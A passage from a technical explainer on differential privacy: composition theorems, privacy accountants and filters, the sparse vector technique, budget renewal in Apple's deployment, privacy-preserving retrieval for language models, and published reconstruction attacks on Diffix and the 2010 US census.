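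Without a δ, no general bound on the total privacy loss can be lower than the sum of the bounds for each answer. Steinke considers k counts, each released with Laplace noise that limits its privacy loss to ε/k, and neighbouring databases in which every count differs by 1. If every noisy answer is above both possible true counts, each loss is exactly ε/k and the total is exactly ε. But this requires the noise to be positive every time, which has a probability of at most 2^(−k), or less than one in a million for 20 answers.

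### Advanced composition

Suppose a survey asks Costa 1,000 times whether she took sick leave, and she uses randomised response with ε = 0.1 each time. She did take leave, so she says yes 52.5 per cent of the time on average. Each yes has a loss of 0.1 and each no has a loss of −0.1. On average she says yes 525 times and no 475 times, for a total loss of 5. To reach the 100 that basic composition allows, she would have to say yes all 1,000 times, which has a chance of about 1 in 10^280.

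In 2010, Cynthia Dwork, Guy Rothblum and Salil Vadhan turned this observation into a general rule, advanced composition. The argument has four steps.

1. Each loss lies between −ε and ε, so its standard deviation is at most ε.
2. The average loss is much smaller than ε. The probabilities of all outputs add up to 1 for both databases, so if some outputs are more likely under x, others must be less likely. Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan used an upper limit of ε(e^ε − 1), and Steinke proves a limit of ε²/2.
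3. Over k answers, the average total grows in proportion to k, but the standard deviation is at most ε√k.
4. The chance that the total exceeds its average by more than ε√(2k ln(1/δ)) is at most δ.

So k answers that each satisfy ε-differential privacy together satisfy it with a failure allowance of δ and

total ε = ε√(2k ln(1/δ)) + kε(e^ε − 1).

If the analyst chooses her questions as she goes along, the losses are no longer independent. The proof still works because the limits in the first two steps hold for each answer, whatever came before it. If each answer has its own failure allowance, the curator adds those allowances to δ.

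For 1,000 answers with ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the first term is 0.1 × √(2,000 × 13.8), or 16.6, and the second is 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.105, or 10.5. The total is about 27, compared with 100 under basic composition. For fewer than 35 answers with the same ε and δ, basic composition gives the lower total, and the curator may use whichever is lower.

Neither total would protect Costa. A loss of 27 multiplies an adversary's odds by more than 500 billion, and even the average loss of 5 in the survey multiplies them by 148. The formula is more useful for working backward from a chosen total to the loss allowed per answer. If the curator wants a total of 1 for the 1,000 answers, each answer can have a loss of 0.001 under basic composition or about 0.0058 under advanced composition. With Laplace noise, the larger allowance reduces the typical error in each count from about 1,414 people to about 244. For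 the hospital with a million patients, the sampling error in a count that includes half of them is above 244 but well below 1,414.

### The exact total

Kairouz and colleagues found the lowest total that holds for every series of ε-differentially private mechanisms. Randomised response is the worst case. Someone who receives a randomised response about whether the data are x or x′ can process it to reproduce exactly the output distribution of any other mechanism with the same ε. Since post-processing cannot add information, no other such mechanism reveals more.

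The total loss from k randomised responses depends only on how many of them are truthful, so it is easy to calculate. For each whole number i from 0 to k/2, the answers together satisfy differential privacy with a total ε of (k − 2i)ε and

δᵢ = Σ C(k, ℓ)(e^((k−ℓ)ε) − e^((k−2i+ℓ)ε))/(1 + e^ε)^k,

where the sum runs from ℓ = 0 to i − 1 and C(k, ℓ) is the number of ways to choose ℓ answers out of k. For the 1,000 answers above, the total comes to about 19. Three answers at ε = 1, like Costa's three problems, have a total of 3 with no failure allowance, or a total of 1 with a δ of 0.34. A one-in-three chance of failure is no protection, so the formula doesn't help her.

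*The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy* (Murtagh and Vadhan, 2015) reports that the exact total is typically 30 to 40 per cent lower than the 2010 formula gives. Murtagh and Vadhan also extended the exact calculation to answers with different costs. This case is much harder because the total depends on which responses are truthful as well as how many, and 1,000 answers have 2^1,000 combinations. They proved that the problem is #P-complete, which means that a fast method for solving it would also give a fast way to count the solutions of every problem in NP.

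This problem is less serious for the curator than the hard problems in query auditing, because Murtagh and Vadhan give a polynomial-time method that comes as close to the exact total as she likes without falling below it. The imprecision only wastes a little of her budget. They built the method into a tool that helps researchers divide a privacy budget among the statistics they want from a dataset.

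### Privacy accountants

Curators now usually leave these calculations to software called a privacy accountant. Many accountants do not add up pairs of ε and δ, because a pair says little about how the loss is distributed. Zero-concentrated differential privacy, for example, describes the loss with one number, ρ, and requires that

E[e^(tL)] ≤ e^(t(t+1)ρ)

for every t ≥ 0, where E is the average over the mechanism's random choices. This limits large losses as tightly as if the loss had a normal distribution with mean ρ and variance 2ρ. The values of ρ for separate answers simply add, and an answer with cost ε has a ρ of at most ε²/2. For 1,000 answers at ε = 0.1 the total is ρ = 5. The curator can convert this back with

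ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)),

which gives 21.6 at δ = 10⁻⁶. Rényi differential privacy, which Ilya Mironov introduced, is more detailed. It keeps a separate limit for each value of t, so the loss need not resemble a normal distribution for the total to be accurate.

If the noise is normal (Gaussian), so is the loss. A count with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ has ρ = 1/(2σ²). The loss has no upper limit, because very unusual outputs can be strong evidence, so the count never satisfies the strict definition, which has no δ. But over many answers, the total loss is much lower than for Laplace noise with the same typical error.

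| Method, for 1,000 counts with a typical error of 14.1 | Total ε at δ = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|
| Basic composition, Laplace noise | 100 |
| Advanced composition, Laplace noise | 27.1 |
| Zero-concentrated privacy, Laplace noise | 21.6 |
| Exact limit for any mechanism with ε = 0.1 per answer | About 19 |
| Exact calculation, Gaussian noise | 12.6 |

Gaussian differential privacy compares the adversary's task with deciding whether a single number came from a normal distribution with mean 0 or one with mean μ, both with standard deviation 1. For k counts with Gaussian noise, μ is √k/σ, which is 2.24 in the last row of the table. An adversary who accepts a 5 per cent chance of falsely accusing Costa can detect real sick leave at most 72 per cent of the time. Knowing only that ε = 12.6 and δ = 10⁻⁶ rules out only detection rates above 99.999 per cent, so a curator who publishes just that pair makes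 the protection look far weaker than it is.

Numerical accountants use the full distribution of the loss. The distribution of a sum of independent losses is the convolution of their separate distributions, which a computer can calculate quickly with the fast Fourier transform. Sarwate and colleagues point out that the pair of neighbouring databases that is easiest to tell apart may change with the number of answers. Accountants avoid this problem by using a single pair of distributions that is at least as easy to tell apart as any real pair. Other accountants, such as the saddle-point accountant, rely on refinements of the central limit theorem. Developers who train AI models on private data need this precision because training may query the data thousands of times.

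An accountant's total applies only if the program does what the calculation assumes. Training programs often process a random sample of the data at each step, which lowers the cost. If each person enters the sample with probability p, a cost of ε falls to

ln(1 + p(e^ε − 1)).

If each person has a 1 per cent chance (p) of being sampled, the privacy loss from an answer with ε = 1 falls to about 0.017. Denning used random sampling itself as the protection, whereas here it adds to the protection from noise. But Sarwate and colleagues report that many programs shuffle the data into batches, while their developers calculate the loss as if each person had entered each batch independently. The real loss may then be higher than calculated.

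### When each answer is expensive

All these savings depend on positive and negative losses partly cancelling, which they rarely do at high values of ε. With randomised response, the loss is positive 52.5 per cent of the time at ε = 0.1, 73 per cent at ε = 1 and 88 per cent at ε = 2.

Zhang calculated the exact total for 100 answers with a total δ of 10⁻⁶. At ε = 1 per answer, it is about 83.5, compared with a plain sum of 100. At ε = 2 it is 199.6 out of 200, and from ε = 3 onwards the difference is less than 0.001. At ε = 2, all 100 losses are positive about three times in a million, which exceeds the allowed failure rate of one in a million, so the total has to cover that case. The 2010 formula stops helping even earlier, at ε = ln 2 (about 0.69), because e^ε − 1 is then at least 1 and the second term alone is at least as large as the plain sum.

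The AI systems in Zhang's survey that protect each answer separately often have a reported ε of 5 to 10 per answer. A hundred answers then have a total ε of 500 to 1,000, unless a closer analysis of the mechanism gives a smaller total. None of the papers on these systems gives a total for a series of answers.

Costa's messages to a solver raise the same problem. If she sends one message a day at ε = 1, the exact formula lowers her yearly total from 365 to roughly 245, which is no more reassuring. To keep the yearly total at 1, the 2010 formula limits each message to an ε of about 0.0096. At that ε, randomised response would give the correct answer to a yes-or-no question 50.24 per cent of the time. A curator can average such answers over a large population, but a solver that needs the fact to solve Costa's problem can do little with such an unreliable answer.

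### Why the noise grows with √k

Under advanced composition, a fixed total privacy budget allows each of k answers an ε roughly proportional to 1/√k, so the noise in each answer grows roughly in proportion to √k. Dinur and Nissim had already found that noise of about √T protects a random database from T queries. Advanced composition gives the same growth rate for every database.

A more ingenious mechanism could not do better for all sets of questions. Steinke considers a curator who publishes how many of n people have each of k yes-or-no characteristics. If δ is at most 1/(100n) and k is at least 200(e^ε − 1)²n, every differentially private mechanism has, on some database, a typical error in these counts of at least

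√k/(16(e^ε − 1)),

or n/10 if that is smaller. The proof resembles a tracing attack. Accurate counts must be correlated with the records of the people they describe, but differential privacy limits the correlation with each person. The two requirements conflict if the error grows more slowly than √k.

This result establishes the rate of growth but not the amount of noise. For 1,000 people, 600,000 characteristics and ε = 1, it shows that the error must be at least 28 people. Gaussian noise that meets the same budget at δ = 10⁻⁶ has a typical error of more than 3,000, which makes the counts useless.

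The √k growth rate is also consistent with the √n limit on reconstruction, since the two are equal when there are as many questions as people. A curator whose noise grew more slowly than √k could not keep her guarantee against someone who asked enough unrelated questions.

### Separate groups

When questions concern groups of people that do not overlap, the total privacy loss is the largest of the separate losses, not their sum. This rule is called parallel composition. Suppose the curator publishes a noisy count of sick leave for each of the three departments, with ε = 0.1 each. Adding or removing Costa changes only the count for Engineering, so the other two counts add no privacy loss and the total is 0.1 rather than 0.3.

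The rule has several conditions. If neighbouring databases differ in the contents of one record, two counts can change, so the cost is 0.2. A second set of counts, by sex, includes the same person again and adds its own cost. The groups must also not depend on who else is in the data. If the curator divides the staff at the median salary, one person's arrival can push someone else into the other half.

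Most importantly, each person must belong to only one group. A hospital that publishes a count of its patients every month cannot treat the months as separate, because someone who comes every month appears in all twelve counts. Similarly, Costa cannot reduce her total by sorting her messages to a solver by month or subject, because they are all about her.

### Several sessions and several analysts

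The argument for basic composition relied on one mechanism finishing before the next begins. But a curator may offer sessions in which each reply depends on earlier exchanges, and an analyst with two sessions open can use each reply from one to choose her next question in the other. *Concurrent Composition of Differential Privacy* (2021) studies this situation.

Without a δ, the ε values of the two sessions still add. Each reply depends on the private data and on the exchanges in its own session, so the likelihood ratio for the full record of both sessions splits into one factor for each session. Whatever questions the analyst chose, the first factor is at most e^(ε₁) and the second at most e^(ε₂), so their product is at most e^(ε₁+ε₂). With a δ, this short proof fails, because each session's factor may exceed its limit for a few outcomes.

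Two analysts who pool their answers are in the same position as one analyst with two sessions. If ten analysts each have a budget of 1, basic composition only guarantees that their combined privacy loss is at most 10. A curator who wants to limit the total to 1 has to count every answer against one shared budget, unless she is sure that the analysts will never share what they learn, including by publishing it.

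Separate budgets still fail more gradually than separate audit logs. Two analysts who pool exact totals can learn Costa's exact salary, but if each has used a privacy budget of 1 on noisy totals, the guarantee against the pair only weakens from 1 to 2. The same is true of organisations that hold records about the same person, and Steinke notes that they need not coordinate to prevent a sudden failure of privacy. But the total budget used on Costa's data is the sum of what her employer, hospital and bank each use, and it may be that none of them knows how much the others have used.

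A curator can save part of a shared privacy budget by reusing her old answers. If a second analyst asks a question she has already answered, she can repeat the same noisy number without using more of the budget, because she does not access the private data again. Repeating it also stops the two analysts from averaging away the noise. Denning's system had a similar safeguard, but an analyst could defeat it by rewording the question. With a privacy budget, a curator who doesn't recognise a reworded question draws new noise and uses more of the budget, but the privacy guarantee still holds.

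## What happens when the budget runs out?

Once a curator's answers have used up the privacy budget, she must refuse every further question that would require her to read the records again, however harmless it looks. Waiting does not restore any of the budget. She can still repeat old answers and calculate new figures from them. To answer more questions, she can increase the budget, which weakens her promise to the people in the records, or collect data about other people.

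The refusal reveals nothing about the data, because the analyst knows how much of the budget each answer used and could have predicted the refusal, as in simulatable auditing. But a database that never answers again is of little use, and researchers have found several ways to make the budget last longer.

### Filters and odometers

Advanced composition requires the curator to fix the number of answers and the ε of each in advance, but curators rarely know how many questions an analyst will ask or how accurate each answer must be. *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (Rogers, Roth and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of an analyst who keeps asking until a noisy answer exceeds a threshold. She might stop after three questions or three thousand, so no ε fixed beforehand describes what she will learn.

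Applying the usual formula to the privacy parameters used by the time the analyst stops works for basic composition but not for advanced composition, as Rogers and colleagues proved. The advanced formula fails because she can choose when to stop. Suppose Costa repeatedly answers the same yes-or-no question by randomised response while the analyst watches the running privacy loss. After any fixed number of answers, the loss might have a 5 per cent chance of exceeding the limit for that number. But if the analyst checks after 100, 10,000 and 1,000,000 answers, she has three nearly independent chances of finding the loss above the limit, and the probability that it exceeds at least one of the limits is about 14 per cent.

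Rogers and colleagues therefore defined two tools. A privacy filter starts with a fixed budget of ε and δ and determines before each answer whether to continue or halt. It guarantees that the whole series stays within the budget, even if the analyst uses earlier answers to choose how much of the budget the next one will use. A privacy odometer has no cap and gives a running upper bound on the privacy loss so far. With probability at least 1 − δ, all its readings must be correct.

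The analyst's stopping trick affects odometers more than filters. A loss that is unusually high for 100 answers is usually still far below the whole budget, so a filter doesn't need to account for it, but an odometer must account for it in every reading. Rogers and colleagues proved that, for a database of n people, this can raise the bound by a factor on the order of √(log log n), which is about 1.6 for a million people. The difference disappears if δ is much smaller than 1/n, as it should be.

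Their own filter was weaker than advanced composition by a constant factor. Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues (2022), in *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy*, removed that loss. If each answer satisfies the strict definition, their filter allows the next one as long as

√(2 ln(1/δ) × Σεᵢ²) + ½Σεᵢ² ≤ ε,

where the sums include the cost of that next answer. What matters is the sum of the squared costs and not the number of answers.

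For a total ε of 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the squares of the individual queries' ε values may add up to about 0.035. That permits 349 counts at ε = 0.01 each, compared with 100 under basic composition. The analyst can also change her plan partway through. After 200 exploratory counts at ε = 0.01, each with a typical error of 141 people, she can use the rest of the budget for one count at ε = 0.12, with a typical error of about 12.

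Whitehouse and colleagues concluded that analysts can have this freedom at almost no loss. *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* (Regehr, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this conclusion depends on comparing against the advanced composition formula, which gives a higher figure than the exact total. A filter that calculates the exact total for the questions asked so far can allow too much disclosure. Suppose an analyst can choose between a question that often gives weak evidence and one that occasionally gives strong evidence, and neither is more revealing in every respect. If she looks at her first answer before choosing which to ask next, she can learn more than if she had settled on either question in advance.

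Regehr and colleagues prove that exact accounting is safe for every budget only if all combinations of the permitted questions can be ranked from least to most revealing. Almost no realistic set of questions meets this condition. Even so, the usual exact filter for ε and δ exceeds its stated values by at most a polylogarithmic factor. A curator who wants a proven guarantee can use the filter of Whitehouse and colleagues, which allows somewhat fewer answers.

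### A separate ledger for each person

These filters charge everyone the same amount for each answer, based on the person it could expose most. But a count of people on sick leave depends very little on someone who is at work. Feldman and Zrnic (2020), in *Individual Privacy Accounting via a Rényi Filter*, instead keep a separate ledger for each person. If the curator adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to a total, and person i contributes qᵢ to that total, the charge to person i is

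ρᵢ = qᵢ²/(2σ²).

Someone who contributes nothing pays nothing. For each question, the curator follows three steps.

1. She calculates what the answer would cost each person, given that person's record.
2. She leaves out everyone whose ledger would go over the cap.
3. She answers from the remaining records, adds noise, and charges the people she included.

Suppose a firm with 10,000 employees publishes a noisy count of people on sick leave on each of 250 working days, with a total ε of 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶. If every count uses up some of everyone's privacy budget, the noise needs a standard deviation of about 85 people. If each person's ledger instead records only the days they are on sick leave, and allows ten of them, a standard deviation of 17 people is enough. The privacy guarantee then holds however many counts the firm publishes, but the counts stay accurate only while few people have reached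 their limit. Someone who is ill for six weeks is left out of the counts after ten days, so the firm would underestimate long illnesses in particular.

Leaving people out is safe because Costa's ledger depends only on her own record and the answers the curator has already published. Removing her from the database would not change who else is included. Feldman and Zrnic also considered a finer measure that takes the rest of the database into account. With that measure, Costa's record could affect when other people drop out, so the answers could reveal something about her even after the curator stopped using her data.

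The ledgers must stay secret. Three charges in Costa's ledger would reveal that she has taken three days of sick leave. Feldman and Zrnic note that the curator can show each person their own ledger without harming anyone else, but she cannot publish all of them, whereas she could publish the single ledger of an ordinary filter.

The method also works without a trusted curator. Each person's device can run its own filter and stop responding when the budget runs out. But if the deductions from the budget depend on the person's data, the device should keep responding, but with replies that don't depend on the data, because silence would reveal that the budget has run out.

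### Paying only for surprises

Sometimes an analyst needs to know only about exceptions. Suppose the firm wants a warning on any day when more than 500 employees are off sick. The sparse vector technique provides these warnings, and the privacy budget it uses does not depend on the number of ordinary days. In the standard version, the curator proceeds as follows.

1. She adds Laplace noise of scale 2/ε to the threshold of 500 and keeps the result secret.
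2. Each day she adds fresh Laplace noise of scale 4/ε to the true count and compares it with the noisy threshold.
3. If the noisy count is lower, she reports "below" and continues the next day with the same noisy threshold.
4. Otherwise she reports "above" and stops.

The whole series uses ε of the privacy budget, however many days it lasts. Continuing after an "above" means starting again with new noise and using another ε. Publishing the count itself uses more of the budget.

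The "below" reports use so little of the privacy budget because a single increase in the noisy threshold covers all the ordinary days together. Adding or removing Costa's record changes each count by at most 1, so raising the threshold by 1 keeps every "below" unchanged. That increase changes the probability by a factor of at most e^(ε/2). To preserve the final "above", the noise in the last count may have to be 2 higher, which contributes another factor of at most e^(ε/2). The total factor is therefore at most e^ε.

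With ε = 1 and 1,000 days, the curator has at least a 95 per cent chance of reporting correctly on every day, up to and including the first "above", when the count is more than 85 people away from the threshold. If she published all 1,000 counts under advanced composition, the typical error in each would be about 244. The advantage disappears if warnings are frequent, because each one uses a further ε of the privacy budget.

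A newer approach charges for what an answer actually revealed rather than for the worst it might have revealed. In this "ex-post" accounting, the cost is a function ε(y) of the output y:

Pr[M(x) = y] ≤ e^(ε(y)) × Pr[M(x′) = y].

In *Privacy Without Regret*, Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury (2026) apply output-dependent privacy accounting to an AI service that generates several candidate responses and selects one with a scoring model trained on people's private preferences. Their method checks the candidates' noisy scores one at a time until it accepts a candidate. The privacy loss depends on when the method stops, not on how many candidates are available, so an outcome with a small loss leaves more of the budget for later requests. They report that the service can answer substantially more requests under a fixed budget than with standard composition. The loss can be made public because it depends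 only on the output. But the curator learns it only after she has released the answer, so she needs composition rules designed for such losses.

### Running totals

Many statistics are updated continually, such as the number of patients a hospital has admitted since it opened. If the hospital adds fresh noise to each new total, every release uses more of the privacy budget, because an admission on the first day affects all later totals. Updating the total every minute for two years would produce about a million releases. To keep the overall ε at 1 under basic composition, each release would need a typical error of about 1.5 million people.

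The hospital could instead publish a noisy count for each minute and add them up. Each admission then affects only one count, but the errors accumulate, and after two years the total is typically off by about 1,450.

The binary-tree counter, which two groups of researchers proposed independently in 2010, does better over long periods. For a stream of eight days, the curator makes a noisy count for each day, each of the four consecutive pairs of days, each half of the period and the full eight days. An admission affects four of these counts, so each count can use a quarter of the total ε. The curator can find the total up to any day by adding at most three counts. For the total after seven days, she adds the counts for days 1 to 4, days 5 and 6, and day 7.

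With a million updates, each admission affects 21 counts, and each running total adds up at most 20 of them. At a total ε of 1, the typical error is at most about 133. After only a thousand updates, the tree is no more accurate than adding up the separate counts, so its advantage depends on having many updates.

This guarantee, which researchers call event-level privacy, covers one admission. For user-level privacy, which covers all of a patient's admissions, the hospital has to cap how many it counts per patient. With a cap of twelve, it needs twelve times as much noise. Some organisations choose a unit in between, such as everything one user does in a day.

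### Budgets that renew

An organisation that collects data indefinitely will eventually use up a fixed lifetime budget, so many set a new budget for each day or month instead. In June 2016, Apple announced that it would collect some usage data under the local model, so that people's data would be private even from Apple.

Outside researchers examined the code and behaviour of Apple's desktop operating system to find out how it managed the budget. *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (2017) reports that each piece of data had an ε of 1 or 2, but the system allowed a total of up to 16 a day across four uses: emoji, new words, links into apps and search hints. An ε of 16 lets an adversary's odds change by a factor of almost nine million. Over a year, the daily allowances add up to 5,840. The researchers praised the deployment but asked Apple to disclose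 its settings, give users a choice, and set sensible limits both per day and for the lifetime of a device.

Apple disputed the analysis at the time. It told reporters that it did not combine different types of data or build profiles of individuals, and that it discarded identifiers such as IP addresses. If nobody can link a person's reports, an adversary learns less than the sum suggests. But users then have to trust Apple not to link them, which the local model was supposed to make unnecessary.

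Renewing a privacy budget does not undo what earlier reports revealed, so how much harm renewal does depends on how often the private facts change. A daily budget can protect what someone did on a particular Tuesday, but it gives little protection to a chronic illness, a home address or a habit. If someone reports the same yes-or-no fact by randomised response at ε = 1 every day for a month, the most frequent answer will be correct more than 99 per cent of the time, even though each report stays within its daily budget.

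In *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry*, Nanayakkara, Ghazi and Vadhan (2025) designed a standard form for describing systems that use differential privacy and filled it in for 21 of them. For systems that publish repeatedly, the most detailed version of the form records how long the budget takes to reset and whether the organisation stops using the data after a fixed total privacy loss. Without these details, a reader cannot tell how long a period a small ε covers.

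### Private documents and language models

The same choices arise when a language model looks up private documents to answer questions. Zhang's survey compares systems that spend their budgets at three stages.

DPSparseVoteRAG uses some of the privacy budget for each answer. It divides the relevant documents into groups, and the model uses each group to vote for the next word or part of a word. A noisy test, based on the sparse vector technique, checks whether the groups' votes support what the model would have written without any documents. The system uses budget for a private vote only when they do not. This reduces the budget needed for a long answer, but the privacy loss from separate answers still adds up.

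MURAG gives each document its own privacy budget and uses a filter like Feldman and Zrnic's. It deducts ε from a document's budget whenever the document's relevance to a question exceeds a fixed threshold, and retires the document after M deductions. Each document's total privacy loss is therefore at most Mε, however many questions users ask. MURAG makes the deduction even if it then drops the document in favour of more relevant ones, so a threshold that is too low wastes the budget.

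DP-SynRAG uses its entire privacy budget before the first question arrives. It generates a synthetic collection of documents under differential privacy, and the model retrieves only from that collection. Answering questions is then post-processing, which uses no more of the budget.

| System | ε per document after 100 answers | What users give up |
|---|---|---|
| DPSparseVoteRAG, ε = 10 per answer | Up to 1,000 | Privacy weakens with every answer |
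| MURAG, ε = 10 and one use per document | At most 10 | Popular documents disappear |
| DP-SynRAG, ε = 10 in total | At most 10 | Details missing from the synthetic collection |

Zhang calculates how quickly MURAG would lose its documents. If each question independently has a probability p of needing a particular document, and the system may use it only once, the document is still available for question t with probability

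(1 − p)^(t−1).

If a document can be used only once and 1 per cent of questions need it, its half-life is about seventy questions. If a quarter of questions need it, the half-life is less than three questions. At the 1 per cent rate, allowing ten uses would typically keep the document available for nearly a thousand questions, but would raise the bound on ε from 10 to 100.

The model is deliberately simple, and real questions are not independent. In one set of a hundred general-knowledge questions, most documents were relevant to only one or two questions, but many documents came up repeatedly in questions that required several linked facts. Doctors who ask a series of questions about the same patients would probably also make MURAG draw on the same documents repeatedly. An average score could hide the decline in answer quality, so Zhang recommends plotting quality against position in the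 series.

The choice also affects whether users can check an answer against its sources. Under differential privacy, the system can show a private document with probability at most δ, whatever the value of ε. DPSparseVoteRAG and MURAG must therefore hide the documents they consult. DP-SynRAG can freely display its synthetic passages, but these are not the original records.

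## How have attacks and budgets fared on real data?

Diffix, a system sold by the company Aircloak, had no privacy budget. It let analysts ask unlimited questions of a private database and added only a little noise to the answers. Dinur and Nissim's theorem implies that such a system is open to a reconstruction attack, and Cohen and Nissim (2018) carried one out on real bank records in *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice*.

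Aircloak's engineers had designed Diffix to resist simpler attacks. Its noise depended on both the wording of a question and the records the question selected, and each extra condition added another layer of noise with a standard deviation of 1. Diffix also withheld small counts and banned many operations, including OR, to stop analysts from averaging out the noise by rewording a question. From December 2017 to May 2018, Aircloak offered prizes of up to $5,000 to anyone who could break the system.

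The linear-program attack needs counts for random groups of people, but describing a random group takes many conditions, and Diffix added more noise to questions with more conditions. Cohen and Nissim therefore used the client numbers as a source of randomness. For each question, they multiplied the client number by a prime, raised the product to a fractional power, and selected the clients for whom a chosen digit of the result was divisible by 2 or by 5. Using 25 primes, five digit positions, 14 powers and two divisors gave them 3,500 questions, each with few enough conditions to keep the standard deviation of the noise at 4.

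The attackers targeted a table of 827 loans from a Czech bank. They knew the client numbers and wanted to learn which loans had the status "C". They chose a range of client numbers that contained 73 loans, asked how many loans in each of several random groups of these loans had that status, and applied Dwork, McSherry and Talwar's linear program to the answers. The attack recovered every value correctly, both for this range and for three others with 110, 130 and 142 loans.

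Far fewer questions would have worked nearly as well. In simulations with 100 records and the same noise, 1,150 questions recovered more than 95 per cent of the values on average, and a laptop solved each linear program in under four seconds. The attacker might not need to know the client numbers beforehand. In another simulation, the same method found 11 of the 12 client numbers in use within a range of about 100, with no false positives.

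A privacy accountant would have detected the problem. If the noise in each answer were independent, one count with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 4 would have an ε of about 1.35 at δ = 10⁻⁶, and 3,500 counts would have a total ε of about 187. To keep the total within 1, Diffix would have needed noise with a standard deviation of about 317, on counts of at most 73 loans. A budget would therefore have protected the borrowers, but Aircloak could not have kept selling an unlimited service.

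Aircloak confirmed that the attack achieved the best possible score in its challenge. It then announced that only two teams had succeeded and that it had fixed both weaknesses. Cohen and Nissim had not examined the new restrictions when they published. *Diffix Elm* (2022), which describes a later version, still analyses this type of attack, but under narrower conditions. The analyst can no longer specify exactly which people an answer includes, and can build the groups only from a text identifier with many randomly assigned characters. These fixes protect only against known attacks.

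### Rebuilding the 2010 census

The United States Census Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics from its 2010 census of 308,745,538 people. Many of them described single census blocks, the smallest areas on its maps, some of which had one resident. Before it made the tables, the Bureau swapped some households' records with those of households elsewhere. It assumed that tables made from the swapped records were safe to publish, but considered the records themselves too sensitive. It released only a 10 per cent sample of them, with further changes and no location more precise than an area of 100,000 people.

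Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023), in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, tested that assumption for the Bureau. They used 34 of the 180 published sets of tables to rebuild a record of every resident's block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. Each published count is the total number of people of certain types in an area, so the tables form a large system of equations whose solutions must be whole numbers. A commercial program found a solution for each area.

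One block in Jefferson County, Alabama, had 16 residents. One table shows exactly one man aged 67 to 69, and another shows exactly one white man in that age group. A third shows that nobody in the block was Hispanic. Someone who knows that a man of 68 lives there can infer that his record lists him as white and non-Hispanic, although no table lists all these facts together. Only one set of 16 records fits all the tables for this block.

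*A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack* (Muralidhar, 2022) objected that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the published tables, and that each reconstruction could assign different identities to the records. Abowd and colleagues answered by calculating how far any two reconstructions of a block could differ. If ages are grouped into 38 bands, 70 per cent of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, have only one possible reconstruction. Over the whole country, no reconstruction can differ from the swapped file in more than 20.1 per cent of its records. An outsider can do the same calculation, and so can tell which blocks they have reconstructed exactly.

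The number of exact solutions grows with each additional table. With 32 sets of tables, the reconstruction was unique for 82.9 million people, and two more sets, both about race, added 14.3 million. The attack did not use the household tables, which might reveal who had a same-sex spouse or an adopted child.

Some households had been moved in the swapped file, so even an exact copy of it would not match people's answers exactly. With ages in bands, 91.9 per cent of the rebuilt records matched a record in the original file on all five characteristics. With ages in single years, 46.6 per cent did.

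### Did the attack reveal more than a good guess?

The rebuilt records have no names. To add them, Abowd and colleagues linked the records by block, sex and age to commercial databases from around 2010, then checked the inferred race and ethnicity against the confidential census. Only 37 per cent of the commercial entries agreed with the census on a person's block, sex and age band, so the researchers repeated the test with accurate details from the census itself. This simulated an attacker who knows his targets well, such as an employer.

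| | Commercial data | Accurate data |
|---|---|---|
| People in the attacker's file | 286.7 million | 276.0 million |
| Linked to a rebuilt record | 166.1 million | 267.8 million |
| Confirmed as correct | 68.5 million | 208.5 million |
| Correct, as a share of links | 41.2% | 77.9% |
| Correct if the attacker guesses the block's most common race and ethnicity | 76.3 million | 205.1 million |

These figures replace lower ones from earlier versions of the attack. Citing court filings, Desfontaines reports in *Demystifying the US Census Bureau's reconstruction attack* that the Bureau had first linked 138 million records and confirmed 52 million.

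The last row of the table reflects the critics' main point, that much of the apparent success was what chance would produce. Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper argued this in 2022, and Paul Francis, one of Diffix's designers, made a similar argument. Many blocks are so uniform that an attacker who assigns everyone the local majority's race is usually right. The critics were correct about the national totals. With commercial data, guessing was right about almost eight million more people than the reconstruction was. Abowd and colleagues concede that the totals are comparable, but say that Ruggles and Van Riper inflated their match rates by letting one common type of record match many people.

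They reply that an overall success rate doesn't measure the harm. In 2020, 96.7 per cent of the people in Lincoln County, West Virginia, were white, so anyone could make a confident guess about a resident's race, whether or not she had filled in her form. Her confidentiality is breached only if an attacker can infer something that he couldn't have inferred without her answers in the tables. Differential privacy is based on the same comparison between what can be inferred with and without a person's data.

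If nine of a block's ten residents are white and one is Asian, guessing that everyone is white is right for nine of them but wrong for the Asian resident. Abowd and colleagues therefore looked at the roughly 3.4 million people who differed from the majority in their block, were the only person there of their sex and age band, and lived in a block with a unique reconstruction. With accurate data, the attack linked 2.4 million of them to a rebuilt record and was right for 95.2 per cent of those. Guessing the majority was right for 2.5 per cent, and guessing at random in proportion to the block's population was right for 20.2 per cent.

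This answers the argument about guessing for that group, with two qualifications. The 95 per cent applies only to people whom the attack could link, so the attack revealed the race and ethnicity of 2.3 million people, or 68 per cent of the group. The researchers also used confidential answers to decide who belonged to the group. An outsider could see which rebuilt records looked unusual, but not which of those swapping had put in the wrong place.

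### The 2020 budget

The Bureau decided it could not reuse the 2010 methods and adopted differential privacy for the 2020 census. In June 2021 it set a budget of ε = 19.61 for the first detailed release, the tables that states use to redraw voting districts. Of this, 17.14 went to tables about people and 2.47 to tables about housing units. The more detailed tables released later used an additional budget.

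The Bureau divided its privacy budget for people among six levels of geography, so no single level used the full ε of 17.14. That total sounds like almost no protection, since it lets an adversary's odds change by a factor of about 28 million. The budget was measured in ρ, the unit of zero-concentrated differential privacy, and totaled ρ = 2.56, which converts to ε = 17.14 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰.

| Level | Share of the budget for people |
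|---|---|
| Nation | 2.5% |
| States | 35.1% |
| Counties | 10.9% |
| Tracts (neighbourhoods of a few thousand people) | 16.8% |
| Groups of blocks | 30.6% |
| Blocks | 4.0% |

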